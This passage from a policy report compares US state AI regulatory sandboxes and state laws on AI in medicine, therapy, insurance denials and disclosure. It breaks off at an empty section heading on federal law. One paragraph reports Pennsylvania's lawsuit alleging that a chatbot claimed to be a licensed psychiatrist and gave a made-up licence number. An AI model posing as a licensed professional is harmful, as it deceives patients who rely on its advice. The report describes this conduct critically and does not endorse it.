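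Finally, she can complain to the Office, which can investigate and end the pilot but cannot award her money. Her complaint may help other patients more than it helps her, because arbitration is usually private and a case that exposed a fault in the AI might never become public. Doctronic's final report to the Office must list legal action against the company, but the contract does not specify whether arbitration counts.

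## How do the sandboxes of Texas and other states differ from Utah's?

Utah approved Doctronic's AI without the consent of the state's medical board. Texas has a sandbox for the same kind of product, but Doctronic would probably have needed the medical board's agreement before starting there. Texas also requires less public disclosure about each test, and no company is publicly known to have entered its sandbox.

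### The Texas statute

The Texas Legislature created the state's sandbox through House Bill 149, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The sandbox provisions are in chapter 553 of the state's Business and Commerce Code, *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025). The Department of Information Resources (DIR), which manages technology for the state government, is responsible for the programme.

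A company needs approval from DIR and from each "applicable agency". An applicable agency is a state department that regulates a type of business, including by issuing licences, and that DIR determines would regulate the company without the sandbox. DIR therefore decides which regulators can veto an application. For software that reads dental X-rays, it might include the dental board but not the medical board.

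DIR must write the application form. Applicants must describe the system and its intended use in detail, assess its benefits and its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, provide a plan for dealing with any harm during the test, and prove that they comply with federal AI laws. Unlike Utah's statute, chapter 553 gives DIR and the regulators no standard for judging an application. It also sets no deadline for a decision.

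In Texas, an approved company may test its system without a licence for up to 36 months. DIR may extend the test if it finds good cause. The chapter doesn't limit the number or length of extensions, or require DIR to ask the regulator again. Utah's 36-month limit includes any extensions.

During the test, the attorney general may not bring charges over a breach of a waived law, and state agencies may not fine the company or suspend its licences for one. The chapter does not mention local prosecutors, who bring most criminal cases in Texas, or lawsuits by injured customers. A local prosecutor would struggle to convict a company for breaking a waived law, but the company might first have to prove the waiver. That could be difficult because the chapter describes the effect of a waiver without specifying who grants it or requiring it to be in writing. In Utah, the relief is in Schedule A of a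 signed contract.

Texas officials cannot waive federal law or the duties and prohibitions in HB 149 itself, such as the ban on AI designed to encourage self-harm and the duty to disclose AI use in health care. The chapter excludes no other state law from waiver, so a company could ask for relief from rules on medical records or telehealth as well as from the licensing requirement.

Each participant reports to DIR every quarter on its system's performance, how it is reducing risks, and feedback from consumers and others affected. DIR must keep trade secrets and "other sensitive information" confidential. It sends the legislature an annual report with the number of participants, the overall performance and impact of their systems, and any recommended changes to the law. The chapter doesn't require DIR to name the participants, publish the conditions of a test or list injuries, so legislators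 could learn that some systems had performed well without learning which ones or how performance was measured.

A regulator has less power once a test is running. If the regulator finds that the system poses an undue risk to public safety, or breaks federal law or a state law that remains in force, it can only recommend that DIR remove the company. The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, a new advisory body of seven members of the public, can make the same recommendation. Chapter 553 gives the council no role in admissions, although ETO says companies apply to it. HB 149 also bars the council from issuing binding rules or overriding a state agency.

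### A sandbox without known companies

Texas has a second AI sandbox, for public bodies. Under section 2054.706 of the Government Code, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence System Sandbox Program* (2025), the Department of Information Resources helps these bodies contract with registered vendors to develop, train and test AI before deploying it. For example, a state agency could use the program to try out software that sorts benefit applications. The program would not help a company that wants to treat patients or advise tenants as its own business.

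Tony Sauerhoff, DIR's executive director, told its board in August 2026 that six state agencies had begun early work in this second sandbox and that several others were interested, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. DIR keeps the test environments separate from other systems and can delete them and their data afterwards. The statute allows testing without full compliance with the usual regulations, but in practice the programme sounds closer to the operational sandboxes that universities run than to Utah's experiment with licensing.

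There is no public record of any company having been admitted to the private-sector sandbox under chapter 553. GovTech mentions that sandbox in its account of the August meeting but names no participant. Texas does not have to publish names, so a company could be taking part without the public knowing, though a start-up with state permission to practise medicine would have little reason to keep it secret.

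Two features of HB 149 may help to explain the lack of participants. DIR must consult the AI Council when it creates the programme, and Sauerhoff said in August that appointments to the council were still pending. The Act also excuses state agencies from its mandatory duties in any year for which the legislature has not specifically funded those duties, so DIR could lawfully leave the sandbox unused if the legislature did not fund it. An agency that relies on this provision must inform the state's budget board and estimate the cost of the work.

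In February 2026, the board of the Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) adopted a statewide AI code of ethics and minimum standards, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. That work helps agencies buy and use AI responsibly, but it provides no evidence on whether AI can safely do a doctor's or a lawyer's job, so other states still have to look to Utah for that.

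### Doctronic in Texas

If Doctronic had taken its Utah proposal to Texas, DIR would presumably have named the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's physicians, and perhaps the pharmacy board as applicable agencies. Each agency named would have had to approve the service before any patient used it.

This is probably where the outcome would have differed most. A Texas board with the same objections as Utah's board would have refused the application or required a physician to keep approving every renewal. That requirement would have kept Doctronic in phase one.

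A medical board with a veto might have caught flecainide in the formulary before launch. But a board made up mostly of physicians could also block a safe service that competed with them. Chapter 553 doesn't require a regulator to explain a refusal, which makes self-interest harder to detect.

The physician named on the prescription would also have less protection in Texas than in Utah. Texas protects a "program participant" from punishment. Doctronic would be a participant, but the physician would not unless DIR admitted them too. Otherwise, the medical board could discipline the physician for allowing their name on renewals they never read. Doctronic might have had trouble recruiting anyone for phase three without the promise that Utah's Division made to named prescribers.

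If the Texas board approved Doctronic, the company would get more time and fewer fixed conditions than in Utah. Chapter 553 does not require phases of physician review, a formulary or a limit on the number of patients, although DIR and the board could require all three as conditions of approval. Doctronic would have 36 months, a year more than its Utah contract allows. At its pace up to September 2026, that would be about enough time to complete phase one.

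Outsiders would know much less about the test in Texas. Utah published its contract, so critics could point to particular drugs and missing safeguards. DIR could publish similar terms but would not have to. Ruth's pharmacist might be unable to check which medicines the AI was allowed to renew, or whether the state had approved the service.

Ruth's right to sue would be much the same in Texas, because neither state's relief blocks a patient's claim. She might be less certain of being told that she was dealing with an AI, because HB 149 defines health care services as those that a licensed individual provides, and a renewal that no physician has seen may not qualify. A regulator could remove that doubt by making disclosure a condition of approval.

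A legal software company would face a more basic problem. The Texas Supreme Court controls who may practise law in the state, and a court hardly fits the definition of a department that regulates "certain types of business activity". DIR might then have no applicable agency to ask, and it probably could not set aside the court's rules by itself. Utah dealt with this in 2026 by allowing its courts to sign agreements.

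### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

Several surveys count Delaware as a third state with an AI sandbox. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists it as "Approved" in *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), and ETO and the Datasphere Initiative also include it. *Testing the Future of AI*, by the law and consulting firm Manatt, lists Delaware among three states that have "already established" a programme by law, but also reports that a subcommittee is still refining the draft legislation.

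Delaware has enacted only an instruction to design a sandbox. On 23 July 2025, Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a framework for testing agentic AI, according to the Governor of Delaware's *Legislative Advisory #20* (2025). The state promised draft legislation by January 2026, according to its announcement in Delaware News. The commission set up a subcommittee for the task, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). However, the draft it put forward is dated 2 June 2026. Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider the proposal until 2027.

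The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) has a different purpose from Utah's law. It would create a new kind of business, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent and owned by a single person or firm. An AIC could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that "anything that a company can do, the AIC can do".

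A committee of ten voting members would decide which companies to admit. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the head of the AI Commission would also have seats. Each applicant would list every law, regulation and licensing requirement it wanted to be exempt from. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, and it could grant an exemption only if the agency that administers the rule agreed.

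Delaware regulators can veto individual waivers, whereas a Texas regulator approves or rejects the whole test. For example, a Delaware medical regulator could refuse to waive the rule on who may prescribe but agree to waive a rule on record-keeping, and the company could go ahead on those terms.

An AIC could therefore in principle ask to practise medicine without a licence, but the draft would stop it from treating patients directly. The draft allows a company to test its product only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity and so cannot be an individual. Doctronic could set up an AIC that checked renewals for a clinic, but not one that dealt with Ruth. The drafters may not have intended this, since the subcommittee's chair, Patrick Callahan, has spoken of protecting "ordinary Delawareans" who deal with AI agents. If the wording survives, the sandbox will be of little use for testing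 AI doctors or lawyers that serve the public.

Each test could last up to 24 months, within a programme that ends after 30 months. Criminal and consumer protection law would apply in full. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) add in their Fortune article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, that the sandbox excludes banking.

The AIC's owner would not have to pay its debts unless the owner gave it too little capital or used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. Zeberkiewicz compares this to the protection owners of any limited liability company have. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because an ordinary company usually has human managers, whom an injured person can sometimes sue for their own carelessness, while an AIC's manager is software with no money of its own. Victims would depend largely on the AIC's capital, and the Secretary of State would set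 the minimum.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that if no American state offers AI agents a legal home, the agents will still do business, but offshore or on anonymous networks that no court can reach. This is plausible for trading or coding, which an agent can do from anywhere, but much less so for prescriptions, because the patient and the pharmacy stay in the state, where officials can enforce the law against both the pharmacy and the company.

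Both writers have a stake in the plan. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State and would chair the committee. She told the AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from the companies registered there, about a third of its revenue.

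That makes outside scrutiny more important, but the draft provides for little of it. The records companies submit would not be public. The committee could choose to publish interim reports, and would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. Nobody could appeal its decision to admit or reject a company.

### Older sandboxes in Arizona and Wyoming

Arizona and Wyoming passed their sandbox laws before the current wave of AI. Neither law is specific to AI, but both could apply to AI products.

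Arizona's sandbox began with finance in 2018, when the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2434* let the attorney general admit companies that had new financial products but no state licence. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Arizona Becomes First State to Establish FinTech Sandbox* describes the original terms. A company could take part for two years, with a possible third, and could normally serve up to 10,000 residents. The programme was due to end on 1 July 2028.

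The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2731* (2022) amended the state's sandbox law to include innovations other than financial ones, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2731*. *Welcome To Arizona's Regulatory Sandbox*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, now invites applications to test financial products "or other innovations" without full state licensure. That wording seems broad enough to cover an AI that renews prescriptions, although Manatt states that sandboxes outside Utah, Texas and Delaware cover only finance, not health care.

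It is less clear whether Arizona would admit an AI prescriber in practice. The attorney general, an elected lawyer with little or no medical staff, decides on applications. The law calls for consultation with the agencies concerned, which appears to give a medical regulator less power than in Texas, where it would have a veto. An attorney general who approved an AI prescriber over doctors' objections would be personally accountable for the decision. There is no public sign that a medical or legal AI company has applied.

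In 2026, Arizona's legislature passed a bill that would have required state agencies to change or remove any rule that created an unreasonable barrier to AI innovation, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. Unlike a sandbox, the bill would have relaxed rules for everyone at once, without a trial first. The governor vetoed it.

Wyoming lawmakers wrote their sandbox law, the Medical Digital Innovation Sandbox Act, specifically for medicine. It passed in 2019 and took effect in 2020. Officials may waive parts of 19 chapters of licensing law, including those for physicians, nurses, dentists and psychologists, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Medical Digital Innovation Sandbox Waiver* (2020). Companies remain liable for damages and subject to all criminal laws.

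Licensing boards have more control in Wyoming than in any of the other states covered here. According to the Wyoming Department of Health's *Medical Digital Innovation Sandbox Application for Waiver* (2021), the department forwards each complete application to the board whose rules are at issue, and the board has 45 days to grant or refuse the waiver. A review committee looks at the product only if the board agrees. The committee then advises the department's director, who must decide within 90 days of the application. The company must pay $500, be organised under Wyoming law and have a physical presence in the state.

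Doctronic might not qualify for Wyoming's sandbox. The Wyoming Legislature's *Medical Digital Innovation Sandbox Act* (2022) covers an "innovative medical digital assessment product or service", but its definitions do not include that phrase. An AI that questions a patient about side effects is clearly assessing something, but it is debatable whether authorising the drug is part of the assessment. The Act's list of chapters also omits the one for pharmacists, so even if the state waived the rule on who may prescribe, a pharmacist could still be unsure about filling the prescription.

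Some of Wyoming's safeguards would have improved the Utah pilot. As introduced, the Wyoming Legislature's *Medical digital innovation sandbox* (2019) required each company to post a bond of at least $10,000, which the state could use to compensate consumers. The enacted section on applications kept a bond requirement. The bond is small compared with the cost of a hospital stay, but patients could benefit from it without first winning a lawsuit. The introduced bill also required the state to post a notice and summary of each approved product online.

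Sensibly, the same bill would have reserved extensions for companies moving toward a permanent arrangement. A test could have run for up to 24 months, with 12 more only if the company needed a change in the law to continue permanently or was waiting for a licence. In Utah, a company can request more time without showing that a law change or a licence is expected.

The law still appears in the 2026 edition of Wyoming's code, but there is no public sign that a company has used it. The small market may be part of the reason. Few start-ups would open an office in the least populous state for a two-year waiver, particularly if they had to persuade a licensing board first.

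The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 32* (2026) mostly creates crimes involving AI, such as using it to promote self-harm, and gives developers some immunity. It does not set up an AI sandbox.

### Connecticut and the states still deciding

Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed Senate Bill 5 in May 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists "planning for" a sandbox among the law's provisions, but the law does not authorize any testing.

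Section 3 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires the state's economic development commissioner to design a programme in which companies could test products under "reduced licensure, regulatory and other legal requirements". The duty begins on 1 July 2027, and recommendations for legislation are due by 1 January 2028. The legislature would then have to pass another law, so Connecticut patients are unlikely to encounter a sandboxed AI before 2028.

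Utah's sandbox is in the same department as the licensing division, while Connecticut put its sandbox under the commissioner responsible for attracting business. The stated purpose of Connecticut's sandbox is "a competitive business environment". The commissioner must consult the heads of public health, banking and insurance, but a sandbox designed to attract companies may set looser requirements than one designed to answer a question about safety.

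Unlike Utah's system, Connecticut's plan requires the commissioner to contact states that already have AI sandboxes and assess whether the states could recognise one another's participants. Delaware's draft would allow such agreements, as did Wyoming's 2019 bill, and Manatt recommends that states align their programmes for this purpose. Recognition would be easiest between states that ask similar questions before approval, but at present their questions differ. Texas's medical board, for example, would have little reason to accept a Utah approval that Utah's own medical board opposed.

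Elsewhere, most sandboxes have only been proposed. Bills in Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Ohio failed to pass in 2025, according to Manatt, and the one in Ohio was not specific to AI. More bills may follow, because legislators have a template. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills, completed one in August 2024 that provides for "regulatory mitigation agreements", the Cato Institute reports. Utah had used the same term in its Act earlier that year.

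The table compares the programmes. Delaware's entry describes a draft, and Connecticut has only ordered a plan.

| State | Legal basis | Who decides | What officials can waive | Duration | Reporting | Publication of terms | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Utah Code, title 13, chapter 72 (until 1 July 2027) | The Office and the relevant regulator | State rules named in the contract | 12 months, up to 36 in total | Monthly to the Office, which reports yearly to legislators | The Office publishes the relief and the proposal, without trade secrets | ElizaChat, Dentacor, Doctronic and later clinical pilots |
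| Texas | Business and Commerce Code, chapter 553 | DIR and each applicable agency | State laws and rules, except the core duties in HB 149 | Up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause | Quarterly to DIR, which reports yearly to legislators | No requirement | None known |
| Arizona | Revised Statutes, sections 41-5601 to 41-5612 | Attorney general, in consultation with other agencies | Licences and other authorisations | Two years plus one (2018 terms) | Attorney general oversees tests | Unclear | None known in medical or legal AI |
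| Wyoming | Wyoming Statutes, title 40, chapter 28 | Licensing board, then Department of Health | Parts of 19 licensing chapters, not including pharmacy | Up to 24 months, plus 12 (2019 bill) | Company keeps records for inspection (2019 bill) | Online notice and summary (2019 bill) | None known |
| Delaware | None yet; draft of June 2026 | Committee, with an agency veto over each exemption | Laws, rules and licences that the company lists | Up to 24 months, in a 30-month programme | Periodic reports if the committee requires them | Company records confidential; public final report | None |
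| Connecticut | Public Act 26-15, section 3 (plan only) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Recommendations due by 1 January 2028 | Undecided | None |

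## What do the hundreds of other state AI bills do?

Few state AI bills would create a sandbox. In 2026, seven states considered bills for sandboxes or similar relief, and only Connecticut's passed, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). By March, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI-related bills, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026).

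Most of those bills don't concern licensed professions. Among those that do, far more restrict AI than relax the rules for it.

### Counting the bills

MultiState, which tracks legislation for clients, counted fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports that states enacted 99 of the 2024 bills and 145 of the 2025 bills. The 2025 rate of 12% is ordinary, since fewer than 15% of all state bills become law.

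The number of new laws has stopped growing, at least for now. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, against 121 by the same date in 2025. Twenty-nine states had passed one, down from 39, although ten of the states that hadn't were still in session. Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states. However, the states that passed laws don't obviously differ from those that didn't.

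The totals depend heavily on what each organisation counts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) uses a much narrower definition than MultiState, while the National Conference of State Legislatures' (NCSL) total is closer to MultiState's.

| Source | What it counts | Introduced in 2025 | Enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI | 1,208 | 145 |
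| NCSL, as reported by the Cato Institute | AI-focused measures | Over 1,000 | About 100 |
| Brennen | AI laws, not including data centre laws | Not given | 159 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI | 210 | 20 |

MultiState's total includes bills on study groups, self-driving cars, facial recognition and state budgets. NCSL's tracker is also broad, but it had listed just over 800 bills by 20 March 2026, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). That is about half of MultiState's total for the same month.

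Legislative procedure also affects bill counts. New York lawmakers often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and MultiState counts this as two bills introduced but, if it passes, one law enacted. In 2026, 23 states could carry over unfinished bills from the year before, so adding the totals for 2025 and 2026 may count some bills twice.

Health care accounts for perhaps 15 to 25% of the bills. Manatt Health counted more than 280 health bills in the first part of 2026, of which 33 became law in 22 states. For 2025, *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (Lattof, 2026) counts 168 health bills in NCSL data, up from 15 in 2023. The Cato Institute counts more than 250 for 2025, while Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* lists 12.

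The number of bills is a poor guide to what companies must do. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts 144 of the laws enacted in 2025. Of these, 67 restrict deepfakes, 22 apply only to public bodies and 27 impose no duties. The remaining 28 require something specific of private developers or users of AI.

### Decisions only a licensed human may make

Illinois passed the law that other states have followed most closely. Its HB 1806, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and limits what they may delegate to AI. According to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), a therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, have any therapeutic communication with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may propose a treatment plan, but only if the therapist reviews and approves it. AI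 may also help with records and notes, but clients must consent before the therapist uses it in a recorded or transcribed session.

The ban on therapeutic communication would rule out a staged trial like Doctronic's, because it bars the AI from talking to the client even if the therapist reads every word.

The Illinois law does not apply to physicians, so psychiatrists are exempt from its limits on other therapists. The exemption is hard to justify if the concern is the software's safety, because a patient would use the same chatbot with either kind of provider.

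Maine and Colorado adopted similar limits in 2026. Maine's law, LD 2082, took effect on 29 July and Colorado's on 12 August. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) calls the Maine law HB 2082. Another Colorado law, effective in January 2027, stops insurers from paying for psychotherapy that an AI performs.

Vermont makes an exception for approved research. Since June 2026, a company there may offer mental health services to the public, with or without AI, only if a mental health professional provides them or they are part of a study approved by a research ethics or privacy board. A company could therefore test a therapy chatbot in Vermont under the rules for research on people, without a sandbox or a waiver. Professionals may also use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if they review and approve the services.

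Licensing boards have also made their own rules, which counts of bills leave out. In Texas, behaviour analysts may not use AI as the sole basis for an assessment or treatment. They must personally check any material AI helped produce and document the check in the client's file. In 2025, New Mexico's legislature told the state's nursing board to write standards for AI.

Twenty-seven states considered 46 bills on AI in health care settings in the first part of 2026, and six states enacted seven of them. Most of the new laws concern mental health, and none of the therapy laws described here would stop an AI from renewing a blood-pressure prescription. Outside Utah, the main obstacle for Doctronic is still the much older ban on practising medicine without a licence.

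Bills in Idaho and Iowa took the opposite approach and would have licensed AI itself. They were based on a model from the Cicero Institute, a policy group. A Board of Autonomous Medical Practice would have issued licences in tiers, according to how much the AI did alone, and a company could have started with a two-year provisional licence under state supervision. Both legislatures adjourned without passing the bills.

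### Titles and implied licences

A second group of laws restricts what software may be called. Oregon, for example, bans nonhuman entities from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse," but the ban does not define what an AI may do for a patient.

Delaware went further in April 2026 with HB 191, which bars nonhuman entities from holding the licences of physicians, physician assistants and nurses, as well as from using their titles. Delaware would have to change this law before adopting anything like the Idaho and Iowa bills.

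California's AB 489, enacted in 2025, bars AI products from using words, letters or phrases that falsely imply a health care licence or suggest that their advice comes from a licensed person. Doctronic has publicised its system as an "AI Doctor", a phrase that might break the law in California even if the company never claimed to have a licence.

Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since July 2026, bans companies from advertising an AI as qualified or able to act as a licensed mental health professional. A company could apparently break this law even if its chatbot performed as well as a therapist, because the law covers claims about ability. Six of the chatbot laws other states enacted in 2026 also ban chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health providers.

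States can sometimes act against the same conduct without a new law. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. The state argues that the company itself practised medicine unlawfully under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act. It is seeking a court order, which it can do without first proving that a patient was injured. No court has yet ruled that the company broke the law, but a win for Pennsylvania would make unlicensed-practice laws a more serious threat to AI companies everywhere.

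### Disclosure and consent

Disclosure laws usually let a professional use AI as long as the patient knows. Texas has two. HB 149 requires disclosure when AI is used in health care that a licensed individual provides. SB 1188 lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they tell the patient, stay within the scope of their licence and review the records that the AI creates.

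Louisiana and Rhode Island require providers to notify patients when AI records or documents a visit. From January 2027, Arizona's behavioural health board will require documented, informed consent whenever a service involves AI.

These rules do little to change care. A patient who learns that AI drafted the notes can object, but disclosure doesn't make the notes accurate. Consent also means less where every clinic in town uses the same software, because patients have nowhere else to go.

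### Human review of insurance denials

Health insurers use AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. Silverboard and colleagues find one principle in the 2026 laws on this practice: an insurer may use AI to assist with its work but may not deny care on the basis of AI alone. For example, Alabama's SB 63, which took effect in October, requires insurers to consider each patient's own history and circumstances and to certify every year that their AI does not rely on group datasets.

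These laws differ more in their details than in their principle. Georgia's SB 544, which takes effect in January 2027, lets AI take part in coverage decisions but requires a licensed health care provider to review and approve every denial. Texas's SB 815 forbids insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". An AI that recommends a denial to a physician would probably be lawful in Georgia but risky in Texas. Arizona reached much the same result without singling out AI, by requiring a medical director to review each denial personally and exercise independent judgement.

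All these laws focus on denials, so insurers can generally let software approve treatment. That makes sense for insurance, where a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, but a mistaken approval in prescribing can injure the patient. A state that copied its insurance law for prescription renewals would have people check the refusals while the AI issued risky renewals without review.

### General duties for high-risk AI

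Colorado made the best-known attempt to regulate AI across many fields. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and would have required companies that use those systems to manage the risks and assess the systems' impact. The legislature replaced the Act before it took effect, after several failed attempts to amend it, one postponement and a federal lawsuit.

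The new law, SB 26-189, covers automated technology used in consequential decisions, according to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. A company can often inform consumers through a prominent notice on its website, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

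Health care providers have even fewer duties under the law, because it exempts medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration and most activities of organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A Colorado clinic that uses AI to help diagnose diabetes will therefore have few duties under the general law, while a Colorado therapist faces strict limits under the therapy law.

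Texas lawmakers also narrowed HB 149 before passing it, removing many of its duties on private companies. The final law bans AI that unlawfully discriminates, but the state must show intent, and unequal results alone are not enough to prove it. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes the same shift across the country, with governors rejecting broad bills and lawmakers returning with narrower ones.

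Legislators have given lawyers far less attention than doctors and therapists. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) surveyed 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found only six on legal proceedings and criminal justice. The Virginia and Utah laws, for instance, require a qualified person to approve certain decisions informed by AI. The six laws govern the justice system's own work, so a company that wants to use AI to advise tenants is still subject to the old rules on who may practise law.

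### One chatbot in four states

A hypothetical company wants to offer a chatbot for anxious adults in Utah, Illinois, Maine and Texas. The chatbot talks with them by text, leads them through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and suggests how to handle the next day. No therapist reads the conversations.

| State | May it operate? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Yes, with conditions | Tell users clearly that it is not human, label any advertisements, and not sell or share users' identifiable health information or messages |
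| Illinois | No | Remove the therapy, or limit the product to administrative and supporting work for licensed therapists |
| Maine | No | Much the same as in Illinois; a chatbot that offers no therapy must still disclose that it is AI if users could be misled |
| Texas | Yes, if it stays short of licensed therapy | Not design it to encourage self-harm; if a licensed clinician uses it in care, the patient must be told |

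Utah's conditions come from HB 452, a 2025 law for mental health chatbots. The law also gives a company a defence against liability if it adopts certain policies. The defence is valuable because such a chatbot may end up doing work that requires a licence. ElizaChat's agreement gave the company 30 days to correct such a mistake. Under HB 452, a company doesn't need an individual agreement to operate.

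In Illinois the company cannot solve the problem by hiring a therapist to supervise, because therapists may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations. It could sell a general wellness app instead, but it would then have to decide which features count as therapy. A breathing exercise is probably allowed, but advice on managing panic attacks that is adjusted each evening to what the user reports looks much more like treatment.

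Maine's position is slightly less clear. Manatt Health describes the new law as a set of limits on licensed professionals, as do Silverboard and colleagues, but Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) calls it a ban on therapy chatbots. The difference could matter to a company that employs no therapists. But even if the law binds only professionals, such a company would still risk breaking the state's ordinary licensing laws by providing therapy.

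Texas has no law specific to mental health chatbots, and its legislature did not meet in 2026. The company would have fewer duties there than in Utah, but less certainty about its legal position. HB 149's disclosure rule applies to care from a licensed individual, so a chatbot that works alone might not have to identify itself as AI. This is odd because users with no clinician to ask need the notice most. The company could also apply to the state's sandbox, if it opens.

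The company therefore cannot sell a single version of this chatbot in all four states. It could sell the therapy version in Utah, get legal advice about Texas, and sell a much more limited version in Illinois and Maine.

### Patchwork or convergence?

Engine, which represents start-ups, sees these differences as a growing burden because a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. It does not consider any single rule the main problem. The White House has used the same argument to oppose state regulation. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, spoke of "fifty states going in fifty different directions" and cited about 1,200 bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members are technology firms, repeated the complaint in December 2026. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026)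 warns of varying definitions and enforcement standards and asks for a consistent national approach.

Hayden, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, argues that the states are converging. Only 33 of the 276 laws in the survey (12%) regulate AI developers or the companies that use their products, and Hayden finds those laws in just 12 states. The rest mostly deal with matters such as deepfakes, schools and the government's own use of AI. Hayden concludes that Americans broadly agree on transparency, safety, holding companies accountable and keeping humans in charge of important decisions.

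Hayden is right that the number of bills exaggerates the burden. A failed bill costs a company some money for lobbying and legal advice, but nobody has to comply with it. But the figure of 12 states looks too low. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists 26 laws from 13 states, enacted in 2025 alone, that impose duties on private developers or users of AI. Hayden's survey also stops at the end of 2025, before states enacted at least a dozen more chatbot laws.

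Some of the 2026 laws add to the evidence that states are converging. Idaho and Nebraska passed nearly identical chatbot acts, and Maine and Colorado borrowed heavily from Illinois. Brennen counts 14 states that enacted laws on companion or similar chatbots in 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. In 2025, only California and New York, both Democratic, passed such laws. The insurance laws also come from states as politically different as Alabama and Washington.

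However, states that share a concern can still adopt different rules. Hayden discusses the Illinois therapy law and Utah's chatbot law together, as examples of states regulating mental health chatbots. Both states are worried about vulnerable people who confide in software, but Utah permits a product that Illinois forbids, and that difference matters far more to a chatbot company than the shared concern does.

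The start-ups' argument is weaker for rules that a company can satisfy in every state by following the strictest one. A chatbot company can tell every user in the country that they are talking to an AI, repeat the notice as often as the strictest state requires, and use one protocol for users who mention suicide. An insurer can have a licensed clinician make every denial. This costs money, particularly for a small company that must pay a lawyer to find the strictest rule, but it does not require a separate product for each state. Neither Engine nor Jones estimates the cost.

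Some of the examples also describe complexity within a single state. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) warns that a business using AI to screen job applicants, write to patients and decide on insurance coverage may face three sets of rules, potentially from the same state. Those are different activities, and a national statute might well regulate them separately too. Engine's most alarming example is a Tennessee law that it says makes it a felony to train AI to provide emotional support. Neither Manatt Health nor Silverboard and colleagues mention such a law in their reviews, so it is weak support for a claim about the whole country.

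The patchwork argument is much stronger where one state allows a service and another prohibits it. No notice or safety protocol would let the therapy chatbot operate in Illinois. The company mainly loses the Illinois market, along with the evidence it might have gathered from users there. Patients may lose a cheap service or avoid a harmful one.

The states mostly agree that AI should not pose as a doctor or therapist and that a person should be responsible for an insurance denial, but they disagree on whether software may ever do a licensed professional's job. A uniform national rule could settle that disagreement only by allowing therapy chatbots in Illinois or banning them in Utah. Utah has published no outcomes from ElizaChat that would inform that choice.

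## What can federal law block, permit or replace?

Utah permits a therapy chatbot that Illinois forbids, but neither state can waive federal law. Utah's contract with Doctronic leaves that law in force. Two parts of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act matter most for an AI that renews prescriptions. One requires a licensed practitioner's authorization before a pharmacy can dispense a prescription drug, and the other lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate some medical software.

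### The licensed practitioner rule

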